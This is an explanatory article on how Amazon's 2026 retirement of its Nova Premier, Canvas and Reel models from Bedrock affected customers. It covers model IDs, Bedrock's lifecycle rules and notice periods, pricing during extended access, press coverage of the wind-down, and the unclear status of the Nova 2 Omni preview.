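# Effects of Amazon's 2026 Nova Model Retirements on Bedrock Customers

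## Amazon Bedrock and the Nova models before the retirements

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon launched in December 2024 and rents to businesses through Amazon Bedrock, a service of its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In 2026 Amazon retired three of these models, Nova Premier, Nova Canvas and Nova Reel, and according to a press report it also stopped developing a fourth, Nova 2 Omni. The retirements mattered most to companies that had built one of the three into their own software, because a program that uses Bedrock must specify a particular model in each request.

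Bedrock lets companies use large AI models without running them on their own computers. A company's program sends a request, containing for instance a question or a photograph, over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and a model on AWS's machines computes the reply. Under the standard pricing for text models, customers make no advance commitment and pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. According to AWS's *Overview* of the service, Bedrock offers more than 100 models from Amazon and other companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Nova customers therefore had many alternatives within Bedrock, though switching was not always easy.

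### How an application calls a model

A request to Bedrock carries a model ID, which identifies the exact model version. The ID of Nova Premier, for example, is amazon.nova-premier-v1:0, which gives the provider, then the model, then the version. AWS's *Supported foundation models in Amazon Bedrock* lists these IDs, including two for Nova Reel, amazon.nova-reel-v1:0 and amazon.nova-reel-v1:1, so a company that used both versions had two IDs to find and replace.

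AWS's launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models* by Danilo Poccia, shows a complete call to Nova Pro. A short Python script stores the model's ID, opens a video file, adds the instruction "Describe this video" and sends everything to Bedrock, which returns a sentence about a rocky shore and a large seashell on a beach. The script contains no part of Nova Pro and is linked to it only by the ID.

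The ID in working code is sometimes slightly longer. AWS spread requests for Premier over three Regions in the United States and did not offer the model from a single Region. (Regions are the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres.) AWS's *Nova Premier* lists the ID for these requests with a "us." prefix, as us.amazon.nova-premier-v1:0. A search of a company's code for the shorter string will find both forms, but a check for exact matches will miss the longer one.

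AWS launched Nova as "available exclusively in Amazon Bedrock", so customers never hold a copy of the models. They therefore cannot keep running a Nova model after AWS removes it, as they could with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A program that still sends the removed model's ID gets an error, and work such as sorting insurance documents or producing pictures for an online shop stops until someone changes the code.

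How much code a developer has to change to switch models depends on how they wrote the request. AWS's *Models at a glance* advertises that customers can swap models "in and out without rewriting code". Bedrock's Converse API, which uses one request format for many models, comes close to that. AWS's sample Converse calls for Nova Premier and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are identical except for the model ID. A developer who had used Invoke, the older style of call, would have to rewrite the body of the request as well as the ID. The Claude sample for Invoke requires a field for Anthropic's version number, and it sets the maximum length of the answer under a different name and in a different place from the Nova sample.

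A video model is harder still to replace. Reel takes minutes to produce a clip, so Poccia's script starts a job, checks every thirty seconds whether it has finished, and then prints the location of the file in a storage area in the customer's account. Poccia then downloads the file with a separate command. An application built around that routine needs either a replacement that works in a similar way or new code. Even models that accept the same request format can give different answers. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) accordingly advised customers to start by listing the model IDs they used in testing and production.

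### The Nova line from 2024 to 2025

Amazon (2024) introduced Nova on December 3, 2024 at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas. Until then, Amazon's AI offerings on AWS had largely consisted of access to other companies' models, according to *Amazon unveils its Nova collection of AI models* (2024), an AFP report in Fortune. Amazon emphasized price, saying the new models cost at least 75 percent less than comparable ones on AWS. It announced six models, five of which were ready.

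Three of the five were what AWS calls understanding models, which take in material and produce text. Nova Micro handled only text and was the fastest to respond. Nova Lite and Nova Pro also accepted images and up to 30 minutes of video per request. Both could take in 300,000 tokens, compared with Micro's 128,000. Lite was the cheap option for routine work, while Pro was for harder jobs, such as analysing financial documents or using other software to complete tasks with several steps.

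The other two models, Nova Canvas and Nova Reel, produced images and video. Nova Canvas generated images from written descriptions and could edit existing ones by replacing part of a picture, extending it beyond its original frame or removing the background. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon Artificial General Intelligence, 2025) stressed the control this gave customers. Nova Reel generated short clips from a description, with or without a starting image. Poccia's example specified a six-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels. Both models added a digital watermark to their output and supported prompts only in English, whereas the understanding models worked in more than 200 languages.

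The sixth model, Nova Premier, was still in training at the launch. AWS made it generally available on April 30, 2025, as its most capable model. (AWS's documentation page for Premier gives the launch date as October 31, 2025, which must be wrong because the model was already available by then.) Premier could take in a million tokens at once, more than three times as many as Pro. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* recommended it for tasks that involve planning many steps and using several tools and data sources.

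Premier could also be used for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers so that it does a particular task nearly as well at lower cost. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) describes using Premier to train a version of Nova Pro to choose and call software tools. The distilled model was 20 percent more accurate at calling APIs than ordinary Pro and consistently matched Premier. A customer might therefore have sent Premier live requests every day, or used it now and then to train a smaller model that handled the daily traffic. Losing Premier would break the first kind of application outright. In the second kind, the smaller model has its own ID, so the customer would instead lose the means of training the next one.

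Amazon released two more specialised models in 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Nova Sonic, for spoken conversation, came out in April. Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which converts documents, images and recordings into numbers that a search system can compare, came out in October.

Amazon announced the second generation, Nova 2, at the next re:Invent, on December 2, 2025. Two of the four models were available to all customers immediately. Nova 2 Lite is a reasoning model whose users can set how long it works on a problem before it answers, and Nova 2 Sonic is a new speech model. Nova 2 Pro was in preview, meaning early access for selected customers before general release, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), and so was Nova 2 Omni. SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands Nova foundation models, adds multimodal support*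 (2025) incorrectly reported that all four were available immediately.

Customers got access to the previews of Nova 2 Pro and Omni through Nova Forge, a service for building customised versions of Nova. CNBC reported on the day of the launch that Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year. In May 2026 AWS's list of supported models still did not include either model, so ordinary Bedrock customers had no published ID for calling them, and few businesses had probably built much on them.

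Nova 2 Omni accepted text, images, video and speech and could produce both text and images, so it combined some of the functions of Premier and Canvas. Amazon intended Nova 2 Pro to be its strongest model, and in the company's own tests it performed roughly as well as its rivals of the time. It equalled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18. The last result does not fully support Amazon's statement, reported by CNBC, that Nova 2 Pro performed at least as well as Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

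The table below lists the general-purpose, image and video models in order of launch, along with Nova 2 Sonic. Inputs and outputs come from AWS's list of supported models, except those for the two previews, which come from Amazon's announcement.

| Model | Launch | Inputs | Outputs | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | December 2024 | Text | Text | Fast, cheap text work such as summaries, translation and chat |
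| Nova Lite | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | Low-cost document analysis and customer questions |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | Harder analysis and tasks with several steps |
| Nova Canvas | December 2024 | Text, images | Images | Making and editing pictures |
| Nova Reel | December 2024 | Text, images | Video | Short clips for marketing, advertising and entertainment |
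| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | The most complex tasks, and training smaller models |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | Everyday reasoning: chatbots, documents, office automation |
| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Speech | Speech, text | Live voice conversation, for example in customer service |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 (preview) | Text, images, video, speech | Text | Programming, long-range planning and other difficult work |
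| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 (preview) | Text, images, video, speech | Text, images | Mixed-media work, such as a whole marketing campaign |

### How widely customers used Nova

Amazon has published only broad figures on Nova's use. On July 31, 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Nova was "now the second most popular foundation model in Bedrock", according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). He did not say whether he was measuring popularity by customers, requests or spending. In December 2025, Rohit Prasad, then the head scientist for Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told CNBC that Nova was the second most popular family of models on Bedrock, behind Anthropic's, and that tens of thousands of organisations used it each week.

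Nova ranked second on Bedrock but had only a small share of the wider market. The same CNBC report cited a July 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put Nova's share of the market for business language models below 5 percent. Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20 and Meta 9. The ranking and the survey are compatible because Bedrock did not sell some of the models that businesses were buying elsewhere. Even in May 2026, AWS's list of supported models included none of Google's Gemini models and only open-weight models from OpenAI.

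Amazon's most recent count of Nova customers is higher, at more than 50,000. It appears in an overview that the company published on July 31, 2026 and updated on October 22. Amazon had reported on July 30 that hundreds of thousands of customers used Bedrock. If it counted customers the same way in both cases, at most about a quarter of Bedrock customers used Nova, and the share could be much lower.

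Amazon has not broken any of these figures down by model. A company that ran millions of cheap requests through Micro and one that made a few pictures a month with Canvas both count as Nova customers, and there is no public figure for how many used Premier, Canvas or Reel. The 50,000 figure therefore doesn't show how many customers had to change their software in 2026. It would also be a poor guide to how many had reason to worry, because two separate events that year are easily confused. For example, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* listed Omni with Premier, Canvas and Reel among the models that Amazon had "begun deprecating".

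In March 2026 AWS gave formal notice that it would remove Premier, Canvas and Reel from Bedrock in September. On July 28 Business Insider reported that Amazon was no longer actively developing those three models or Nova 2 Omni. The report concerned how Amazon was assigning its engineers and included no end date for Omni.

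## How Bedrock retires a model

In March 2026 AWS began retiring Nova Premier, Canvas and Reel under rules that apply to every provider's models on Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets out these rules for models launched before September 7, 2026, which include every Nova model described so far. (The word "Legacy" in the title refers to the older policy. A model can come under it and still be fully available.)

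### From Active to end of life

A model on Bedrock is Active, Legacy or at end of life (EOL). The provider is still working on an Active model, and customers can use it without restriction. A Legacy model has an EOL date, but existing customers can still use it. On that date or soon after, AWS removes the model from Bedrock and requests to it fail.

AWS promises to keep a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch, including at least six months as Legacy before EOL. A provider could therefore move a model to Legacy only six months after launch. Premier became Legacy less than 11 months after its general release. The 12 months run from the model's launch, regardless of when a customer adopted it. A company that built its first application on Premier at the end of February 2026 got the notice about two weeks later and had six and a half months of use in total.

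AWS does not migrate customers' applications. After EOL, Bedrock returns an error for the old model ID instead of redirecting requests to a newer model. The only exception is for customers who have privately arranged continued access with the model's provider, which for Nova is Amazon itself. AWS gives no terms or prices for such arrangements, so few customers could have planned on getting one.

### What a customer loses on the first day of Legacy

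As soon as a model becomes Legacy, at least six months before EOL, new customers can no longer start using it. Existing customers can't buy new Provisioned Throughput, which is model capacity that a customer reserves instead of paying for each request. They also can't start new fine-tuning jobs, which train the model further on their own examples.

A company that already calls the model and pays by the token may not notice the restrictions, because its requests go through as before. They affect companies that had plans for the model. Customers had been able to reserve capacity for Canvas since April 2, 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. An online shop that had tried Canvas in early 2026 and planned to reserve capacity for a summer sale would have lost that option at the end of March. By July, new customers had no access to Premier, Canvas or Reel,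 according to eWEEK.

AWS may also withdraw a Legacy model from an existing customer who has not called it for 15 days. This rule was hard to find in the spring of 2026. In May AWS's *Model lifecycle*, an earlier version of the same page, warned only that customers might lose access "due to inactivity". The figure of 15 days was in an AWS blog post from April, which HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, republished as *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*. The post refers to inactive accounts, so the rule apparently applies to each AWS account separately. A company that keeps its test and live systems in different accounts could lose the model in the test account while still having access in the live one.

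The rule is most dangerous for work that runs rarely. Suppose a company uses Premier only to summarise its suppliers' contracts on the first day of each quarter, and last ran the job on January 1, 2026. Premier becomes Legacy on March 13. The company doesn't call it in the next 15 days, so AWS may withdraw access by March 28, in which case the April 1 job would fail. Premier remains on Bedrock for active customers until September 14, so a manager who had read only that date would expect the April and July jobs to run, but both could fail.

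AWS says only that it "may" cut off inactive accounts, so some quarterly jobs will have run normally, but customers can't rely on that. Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a developer's guide, recommends sending the old model a small scheduled request for as long as the customer might need it. One short request a week would be enough, and at Bedrock's prices per token it would cost next to nothing. The guide's main reason is that a company that has switched may want to switch back if the new model performs badly, and by then it may not have called the old one for weeks.

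### Customised models

Different rules apply to a company that fine-tuned a model before it became Legacy. Its custom version still runs on Bedrock and requires computing capacity. The company can use Provisioned Throughput, which AWS bills by the hour, or an on-demand deployment, which AWS introduced on July 16, 2025 and bills by the token.

During the Legacy period, the company can keep using its existing on-demand deployments and create new ones for models it customised earlier. It can also keep any Provisioned Throughput it set up before the Legacy date, but it can't add more. It can't fine-tune the Legacy model again, for example to correct it with recent data.

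These rules could leave some companies unable to use their fine-tuned models. According to Barking Iguana, on-demand deployments work only in two US Regions, and only for a short list of base models and for versions customised on or after July 16, 2025. A company that fine-tuned a model before that date and later gave up its Provisioned Throughput to save money could not run the model once its base model became Legacy. A company that still has Provisioned Throughput should not delete it until the replacement works, because it can't get the capacity back.

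AWS retires a customised model no later than the base model it came from. It tells customers to start migrating as soon as the Legacy notice arrives and to finish before EOL. This takes longer than switching an ordinary application, because the customer has to train a new version on another base model and test it before moving work to it. Reserved capacity adds to the cost, since the customer pays for both versions while they are running. Customers can get a lower rate by committing to Provisioned Throughput for one or six months, but they can't cancel the commitment early.

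### Public extended access

For models with an EOL date after February 1, 2026, AWS divides the Legacy period into two parts. After at least three months, the model enters public extended access, which lasts at least three more months and ends at EOL. Active customers can keep using the model during extended access, but AWS tells them to expect higher prices, set by the model's provider. The first Legacy notice includes the date extended access starts and any planned price change, so customers have at least three months to stop using the model or budget for the increase.

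Some customers are exempt from the increase. In its April post, AWS promised that anyone with a private pricing agreement or Provisioned Throughput would keep their current terms. AWS also warned that it was unlikely to approve requests for higher quotas (the limits on how much an account may use a model) during extended access. A company whose traffic is growing could therefore run out of capacity before AWS retires the model.

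Staying on an older model can cost twice as much as moving to a newer one. In August 2026, AWS's Bedrock price page listed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, effective from December 1, 2025. The much newer Claude Sonnet 5 had a standard price of $3 and $15, which applied after a launch discount ended on August 31. At these prices, a customer who sent 100 million tokens a month and received 20 million back would pay $1,200 a month for the old model and $600 for the new one.

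The price increase does not seem to be automatic. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 were also in extended access in August, but the page's table of extended-access prices listed only the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In May 2026, AWS's schedule gave extended access dates of June 10 for Claude 3 Haiku and April 7 for five of Meta's Llama models, but it had only a dash for Amazon's own Premier, Canvas and Reel. It also had a dash for Titan Image Generator G1 v2, an older Amazon image model due to reach EOL in June. The dash probably means that Amazon planned no extended access phase for these models, and therefore no price increase linked to one. AWS writes "To be announced" when a provider has yet to choose a date, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 and many others in the autumn. The entries for Canvas and Reel still had a dash after both models had been retired.

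The dash does not prove that Nova customers paid the same price until the end. AWS does not explain it, and the company's written rule makes no exception for Amazon's models. Under that rule, a model with an EOL date after February 1, 2026 "will enter" extended access after at least three months. The dash also does not show whether AWS kept approving higher quotas for Nova. To find out, a customer would have had to check the Legacy notice and the monthly bills.

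### How to check a model's state

AWS sends Legacy notices by email and posts them in the Bedrock console and on the AWS Health Dashboard, a page that shows customers events affecting their accounts. By default, the emails go to the account's root user, usually whoever opened the account, and to its operations, security and billing contacts. These people may not work on the application that uses the model, so Barking Iguana recommends a scheduled program that checks the model's state and raises an alarm when it changes.

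The program can get this information from Bedrock in a field called modelLifecycle. The command GetFoundationModel returns it for one model, and ListFoundationModels returns it for every model on offer. *Lab 2a*, a programming exercise on Bedrock, prints the result of such a query for the Region us-east-1, in Northern Virginia. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4 contains this:

`'modelLifecycle': {'status': 'LEGACY'}`

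The entry above it, for the programming model Qwen3 Coder Next, has ACTIVE in the same place. Those are the only two values that AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* allows for the status, so a program should not wait for one that reads "EOL". The field can also hold four dates:

| Name in the field | Date |
|---|---|
| startOfLifeTime | Launch |
| legacyTime | Start of Legacy |
| publicExtendedAccessTime | Start of public extended access |
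| endOfLifeTime | EOL |

All four are optional, and the Claude Sonnet 4 entry in the exercise has none of them. A program that checked only for an EOL date would not have detected that this model was being retired. An application that calls a model through a multi-Region ID, such as the "us." ID for Premier, depends on the underlying model's state.

A model's status can differ between Regions because AWS sometimes retires a model in stages. Claude 3 Haiku reached EOL in Northern Virginia and many other Regions on September 10, 2026, but it did not become Legacy in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore until October 10. On October 1, a request to the same model ID would have failed in Northern Virginia but worked in Mumbai. Developers therefore have to check the status in the Region their application uses.

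Customers in the later Regions got much less time. In Mumbai, Claude 3 Haiku entered Legacy and extended access on the same day and reached EOL just under five weeks later, on November 13. That does not meet the six-month minimum if AWS applies it to each Region separately. AWS does not explain the discrepancy, but it may count from the first notice in any Region, which for this model came in March. Customers elsewhere would be wise to treat a retirement in one large Region as a warning.

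### The policy for models launched from September 7, 2026

AWS changed the rules for new models in September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle* now covers only the new policy, which keeps the three states, the 15-day rule and the restrictions on customised models. The main change is the length of notice. Most models still have a six-month Legacy period, but some have only 45 days. AWS does not list the models with the shorter period on that page, so customers have to check each model's documentation page, called its model card.

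The card also gives an "EOL no sooner than" date, which replaces the general 12-month promise. For many models the terms have hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came to Bedrock on September 8, 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an earliest EOL date of September 8, 2027 and a Legacy period of at least six months. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives equivalent terms for a model that arrived a week earlier, under the old policy. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception because it follows OpenAI's own retirement terms and has no minimum period on Bedrock.

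A 45-day notice period would be a serious problem for the company with the quarterly job. It could begin and end between two runs, and the company might learn of the retirement only when the job failed. Even a monthly job might run only once during the notice period. The new policy does not mention public extended access, so customers of these models presumably face no such price increase but also have no guaranteed second phase.

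The policy change affected customers who were choosing a replacement in September, because two models with similar abilities and prices could now have very different notice periods. It did not shorten the notice for Premier, Canvas or Reel, which came under the old policy.

### How Nova's notice compared with others

The table shows the scheduled dates for Nova and some other models that AWS retired from Bedrock in 2026. The dates come from the May and autumn versions of AWS's schedule.

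| Model | Legacy | EOL | Notice | Extended access from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier, Canvas and Reel | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months | No date given |
| Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 v2 | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 6 months | No date given |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B and four Llama 3.2 models | January 7, 2026 | July 7, 2026 | 6 months | April 7, 2026 |
| Cohere Command R and R+ | February 19, 2026 | August 19, 2026 | 6 months | May 19, 2026 |
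| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku, most Regions | March 10, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 6 months | June 10, 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku, Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore | October 10, 2026 | November 13, 2026 | 5 weeks | October 10, 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | October 1, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | 8 months | March 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zurich | August 25, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 9 months | December 1, 2025 |

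Like most other Bedrock customers, Nova customers got the minimum time to rewrite and test their software. Meta and Cohere also gave their customers the minimum, while Anthropic allowed two or three months more in some cases. Nova customers may have been slightly better off on price, since the other companies' customers had a date from which they could expect to pay more.

At least one other host has given less than six months' notice. Weights & Biases, which also hosts other companies' models, announced the retirement of the open-weight model GLM-5-FP8 on April 24, 2026 and removed it 17 days later, on May 11. Cloud partners also set their own retirement dates for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, so a Bedrock customer who follows Anthropic's schedule may have the wrong date.

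Customers who moved off a Nova model could soon face another retirement. On September 30, the day Canvas and Reel reached EOL, AWS moved 26 models from nine other providers to Legacy, with removal due on March 30, 2027. They included Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and three of Google's Gemma models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AWS had used in its April blog post as its example of a newer model to switch to, became Legacy on October 8.

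## When Premier, Canvas and Reel ended, and why Omni had no end date

AWS scheduled Nova Premier and the first version of Nova Sonic, its speech model, for removal from Bedrock on September 14, 2026, and Nova Canvas and Nova Reel for September 30. Nova 2 Omni had no published end date. Amazon had offered it only as a preview, and AWS can end a preview at any time.

### The formal schedule

The dates below come from the lifecycle schedule that AWS had on its website in May 2026.

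| Model | Model ID | Regions | Legacy | EOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | amazon.nova-premier-v1:0 | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon | March 13, 2026 | September 14, 2026 |
| Nova Sonic (first version) | amazon.nova-sonic-v1:0 | Northern Virginia, Stockholm, Tokyo | March 13, 2026 | September 14, 2026 |
| Nova Canvas | amazon.nova-canvas-v1:0 | Northern Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo | March 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
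| Nova Reel 1.0 | amazon.nova-reel-v1:0 | Northern Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo | March 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| Nova Reel 1.1 | amazon.nova-reel-v1:1 | Northern Virginia | March 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |

Each model had the same EOL date in every listed Region, so customers could not gain time by moving their requests to another, as some Claude 3 Haiku users could. The two deadlines were 16 days apart. An online shop that wrote product descriptions with Premier and made pictures with Canvas would have had to stop generating descriptions first, but could have kept making pictures until the end of the month.

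Most news accounts left out the first Nova Sonic. eWEEK gave the September dates for Premier, Canvas and Reel, but the only Sonic model it mentioned was the newer Nova 2 Sonic, which Amazon was reportedly still developing. A company that ran a telephone service on the first Sonic could have wrongly concluded from this that its application was safe. It had an obvious replacement, though, because Nova 2 Sonic had been available to all customers for more than three months when the notice came.

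That is the usual order on Bedrock, where providers mostly retire a model after releasing a newer version. Canvas and Reel were exceptions because none of the second-generation Nova models produced video, and the only one that produced images, Omni, was still in preview.

By November 4, AWS had moved Canvas, both versions of Reel and the first Sonic to its list of removed models, which customers can no longer use. Premier was not on that list.

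### The July 28 report and Amazon's response

On July 28, 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its main Nova models and moving staff and computing power to a new frontier model meant to compete with the best available. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, which carries that day's Reuters story. Amazon had cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence group the week before.

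Several employees described Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel as in "KTLO" mode, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon overhauls its AI strategy, sunsetting most of its flagship models* (2026). KTLO stands for "keep the lights on", which software engineers say of a product they maintain for existing users but no longer develop. The team would typically fix a fault that stopped the model from working, but would not train a better version.

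KTLO is not one of Bedrock's lifecycle states, and customers cannot look up whether a model is in it. AWS describes an Active model as one that its provider "is actively working on", so a model in KTLO should not stay Active for long. But a company could stop developing a model months before giving formal notice, and customers would see no change in the model's status.

Business Insider's report that Amazon had stopped developing these models is easier to believe for Premier, Canvas and Reel than for Omni, because AWS had already given those three an end date. The report added little to the notices their customers had received in March. AWS had published nothing about Omni's future, and the only evidence that Amazon had stopped developing it was what unnamed employees told Business Insider. If they were right, Amazon stopped prioritizing Omni less than eight months after announcing it. Several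 employees also said that Amazon had disclosed almost nothing about its plans for Nova and that the direction was uncertain inside the company too, according to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*.

Amazon did not deny any of this in its published replies. A spokesperson told Business Insider that AI models were still among the most important things Amazon was working on. The spokesperson added that the company changed its range according to what customers needed and always gave them "clear guidance and migration paths". Amazon told Reuters that it was "continuing to invest in and support the Nova models our customers rely on today". PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* quoted a statement in which Amazon said that it generally supported models in production "for extended periods".

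The quoted replies do not name any of the four models, so they are of little use to customers. A company that relied on Canvas that day could have read the statement to Reuters as a promise that Canvas would continue, although AWS was due to remove it nine weeks later. The term "extended period" is also vague. Canvas was on Bedrock for just under 22 months, and Premier was scheduled to be there for 16 and a half.

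The Next Web reported that Amazon would keep Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, the customisation service Nova Forge, and Nova Act, a tool for building software agents. This list was more useful than the general statements because customers could see which products were missing.

### How much time customers had

Customers who acted on the formal notice had 185 days before Premier's EOL date and 184 days before the EOL date for Canvas and Reel. Those who first heard of the retirements on July 28 had 48 days for Premier and 64 for Canvas and Reel. Excluding weekends and Labor Day, that left US customers 32 full working days to replace Premier and 44 to replace the other two.

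Much of the news coverage, including the Reuters story, PYMNTS, Shopifreaks and The Next Web, described Amazon as winding down the models but did not give these September deadlines. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* said the models would "stay online" for existing customers. That accurately described what KTLO means, but a Premier customer who read it might have seen no reason to hurry. eWEEK's article of July 30 was more useful because it separated the formal retirements from the report about development and urged customers to finish testing before the deadlines.

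A paying customer could learn about a retirement from the press, because AWS's notices may not reach the people who work on the application. Some companies also used Nova without dealing with AWS at all. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, offered Premier on its *Amazon* page. A developer who used Premier that way had no reason to be on AWS's mailing list and would have depended on OpenRouter to pass on the news. Similarly, a business that bought a product built on Premier, such as a document sorter, would have depended on the software company that sold it.

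For a simple application, 48 days was probably enough, since a developer can change a model ID in minutes and test the new model on a few hundred old requests within a week. An insurer that used Premier to assess claims would have found the deadline much harder to meet, because it might need to compare two models over a full month of claims and then get approval from its legal and security departments. With six months' notice, it could have run the comparison in April and had the summer to correct any problems.

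### Nova 2 Omni

Amazon presented Omni as a way to avoid combining several specialised models. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025), it could take in a million tokens at once, work with text in more than 200 languages, understand speech in 10, and transcribe and summarise conversations between several people. It could also edit images from ordinary written instructions, keep a character looking the same across images, and place readable text in them. A company using Canvas for images and another model for text might reasonably have hoped to move both jobs to Omni.

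Only Nova Forge customers could try it, and they had to ask their AWS account team for access.

Public sources since then show no general release or shutdown. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova Documentation* still presented Omni as part of the second generation. On July 30, eWEEK noted that Amazon had published no EOL date for it and that the reported KTLO status was not a confirmed shutdown. In August, LLM Reference's *Amazon Nova 2 Omni*, an entry in an independent model catalogue, still described it as an early-access model that ordinary customers could not buy by the token. On November 4, Omni was not on AWS's list of models due to end or its list of models that had ended.

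Omni's absence from those lists does not show that it was still running, because AWS may never have meant them to cover a model in limited preview. Customers' accounts are also unlikely to settle the question, because AWS's Service Terms make information about previews confidential. A Nova Forge customer who lost access to Omni might not have been free to say so.

The same terms, in the version of May 11, 2026, leave preview customers with very little protection:

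- AWS can suspend or end access at any time.
- It can change or remove features and raise or lower usage limits.
- Its service level agreements, which set standards for how reliably a service must run, do not apply.
- It does not promise that the product will ever become generally available.
- Data that a customer stored in the preview may be deleted or become inaccessible when access ends.

When AWS makes a product generally available, access to the preview version ends automatically, and AWS may not carry over the customer's data. A company with a working application on the Omni preview would therefore have needed to plan for a change whether Amazon released the model or abandoned it.

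In the AWS Customer Agreement, AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues "a material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer is using. This promise does not cover previews. Premier was generally available, but its customers got only six months' notice, so AWS presumably does not regard a single model as a material functionality of Bedrock. Bedrock also has a rule that a model stays available for at least 12 months. Even if AWS had applied that rule to the Omni preview and counted from the announcement on December 2, 2025, it would have protected users only until December 2, 2026.

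Amazon encouraged customers to expect more than its terms gave them. In its announcement of the Nova 2 models, it told Nova Forge customers that early access to Omni would give them "a head start in building applications". But the Service Terms state that previews are for evaluation and, unless AWS tells the customer otherwise, unsuitable for sensitive data. AWS had also suggested using Omni to transcribe customer support calls, which often contain names, addresses and account details. A company that followed both this suggestion and the terms could have tested Omni only on invented calls.

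A preview customer could still learn things such as whether one model that handles both text and images suited its work. The sensible course was to keep the live application on a generally available model and use Omni only for trials. If Omni disappeared, a marketing department that had already moved its campaigns to it could have lost its tools without warning, rather than just an experiment.

### The launch date on Premier's model card

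AWS's model card for Premier lists an end-of-life (EOL) date 47 days before the earliest one the card says was possible. The card gives a launch date of October 31, 2025 and an "EOL no sooner than" date of October 31, 2026, but it lists the actual EOL date as September 14, 2026.

Whether AWS kept its promise of at least 12 months on Bedrock depends on the launch date:

| Launch date | Source | Earliest EOL allowed | Time on Bedrock by September 14, 2026 | 12-month rule |
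|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2025 | AWS's launch announcement | April 30, 2026 | About 16½ months | Met |
| October 31, 2025 | Premier's model card | October 31, 2026 | About 10½ months | Missed by 47 days |

The evidence for the April date is much stronger. In its launch announcement, AWS named the three Regions where customers could use Premier and invited them to start building with it in the Bedrock console. OpenRouter also gives October 31, 2025 as Premier's release date, but that doesn't outweigh an announcement made six months earlier. OpenRouter may have listed the date it added the model, or one site may have copied the other.

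A wrong launch date on the card probably explains the contradiction. The "no sooner than" date is exactly one year after that launch date, so AWS seems to have calculated one from the other. With the correct launch date, it would be April 30, 2026, and the September retirement was allowed. Premier also spent just over six months as Legacy, which meets AWS's policy whichever launch date is right.

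The error could still have misled a customer. AWS defines the "no sooner than" date as one before which a model will not reach EOL, and a manager who had read only that line would have planned to finish the move in October. AWS states that only the dates on its lifecycle page apply to Bedrock, although it wrote that note to address cases where model providers publish different dates. The lifecycle page gave September 14, as did the card a few lines further down. A customer who saw both dates had good reason to work to the earlier one.

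### Whether AWS removed Premier on schedule

No public record confirms that AWS switched Premier off on September 14. The model card still listed it as Legacy on September 23. That could have been an ordinary delay, since AWS removes models "on, or soon after" the EOL date and may update its documentation after that.

The November 4 lifecycle page is more puzzling. AWS had divided its schedule into models with an upcoming EOL date and models past theirs, but Premier was in neither group. The first Sonic, which had the same dates as Premier, was listed among the models past EOL.

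Premier's absence from both lists has three possible explanations. AWS may have removed the model as planned and left it off the list of removed models by mistake. It may have postponed the removal, but Premier should then have appeared among the models with a coming date. Or it may have made Premier Active again, which would fit, since neither list includes Active models. That would be strange for a model that Amazon had reportedly stopped developing, and Amazon does not appear to have announced such a change.

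Premier's absence from the list of ended models is most likely a mistake, because other removals are missing too. As of May, AWS planned to remove Claude 3 Sonnet from Northern Virginia and six other Regions on July 30. The November page gives later dates for that model in five different Regions but omits the July removal. It has a similar gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 in four Regions in Asia and Australia. Because the list was clearly incomplete, Premier's absence is weak evidence that AWS had kept it running.

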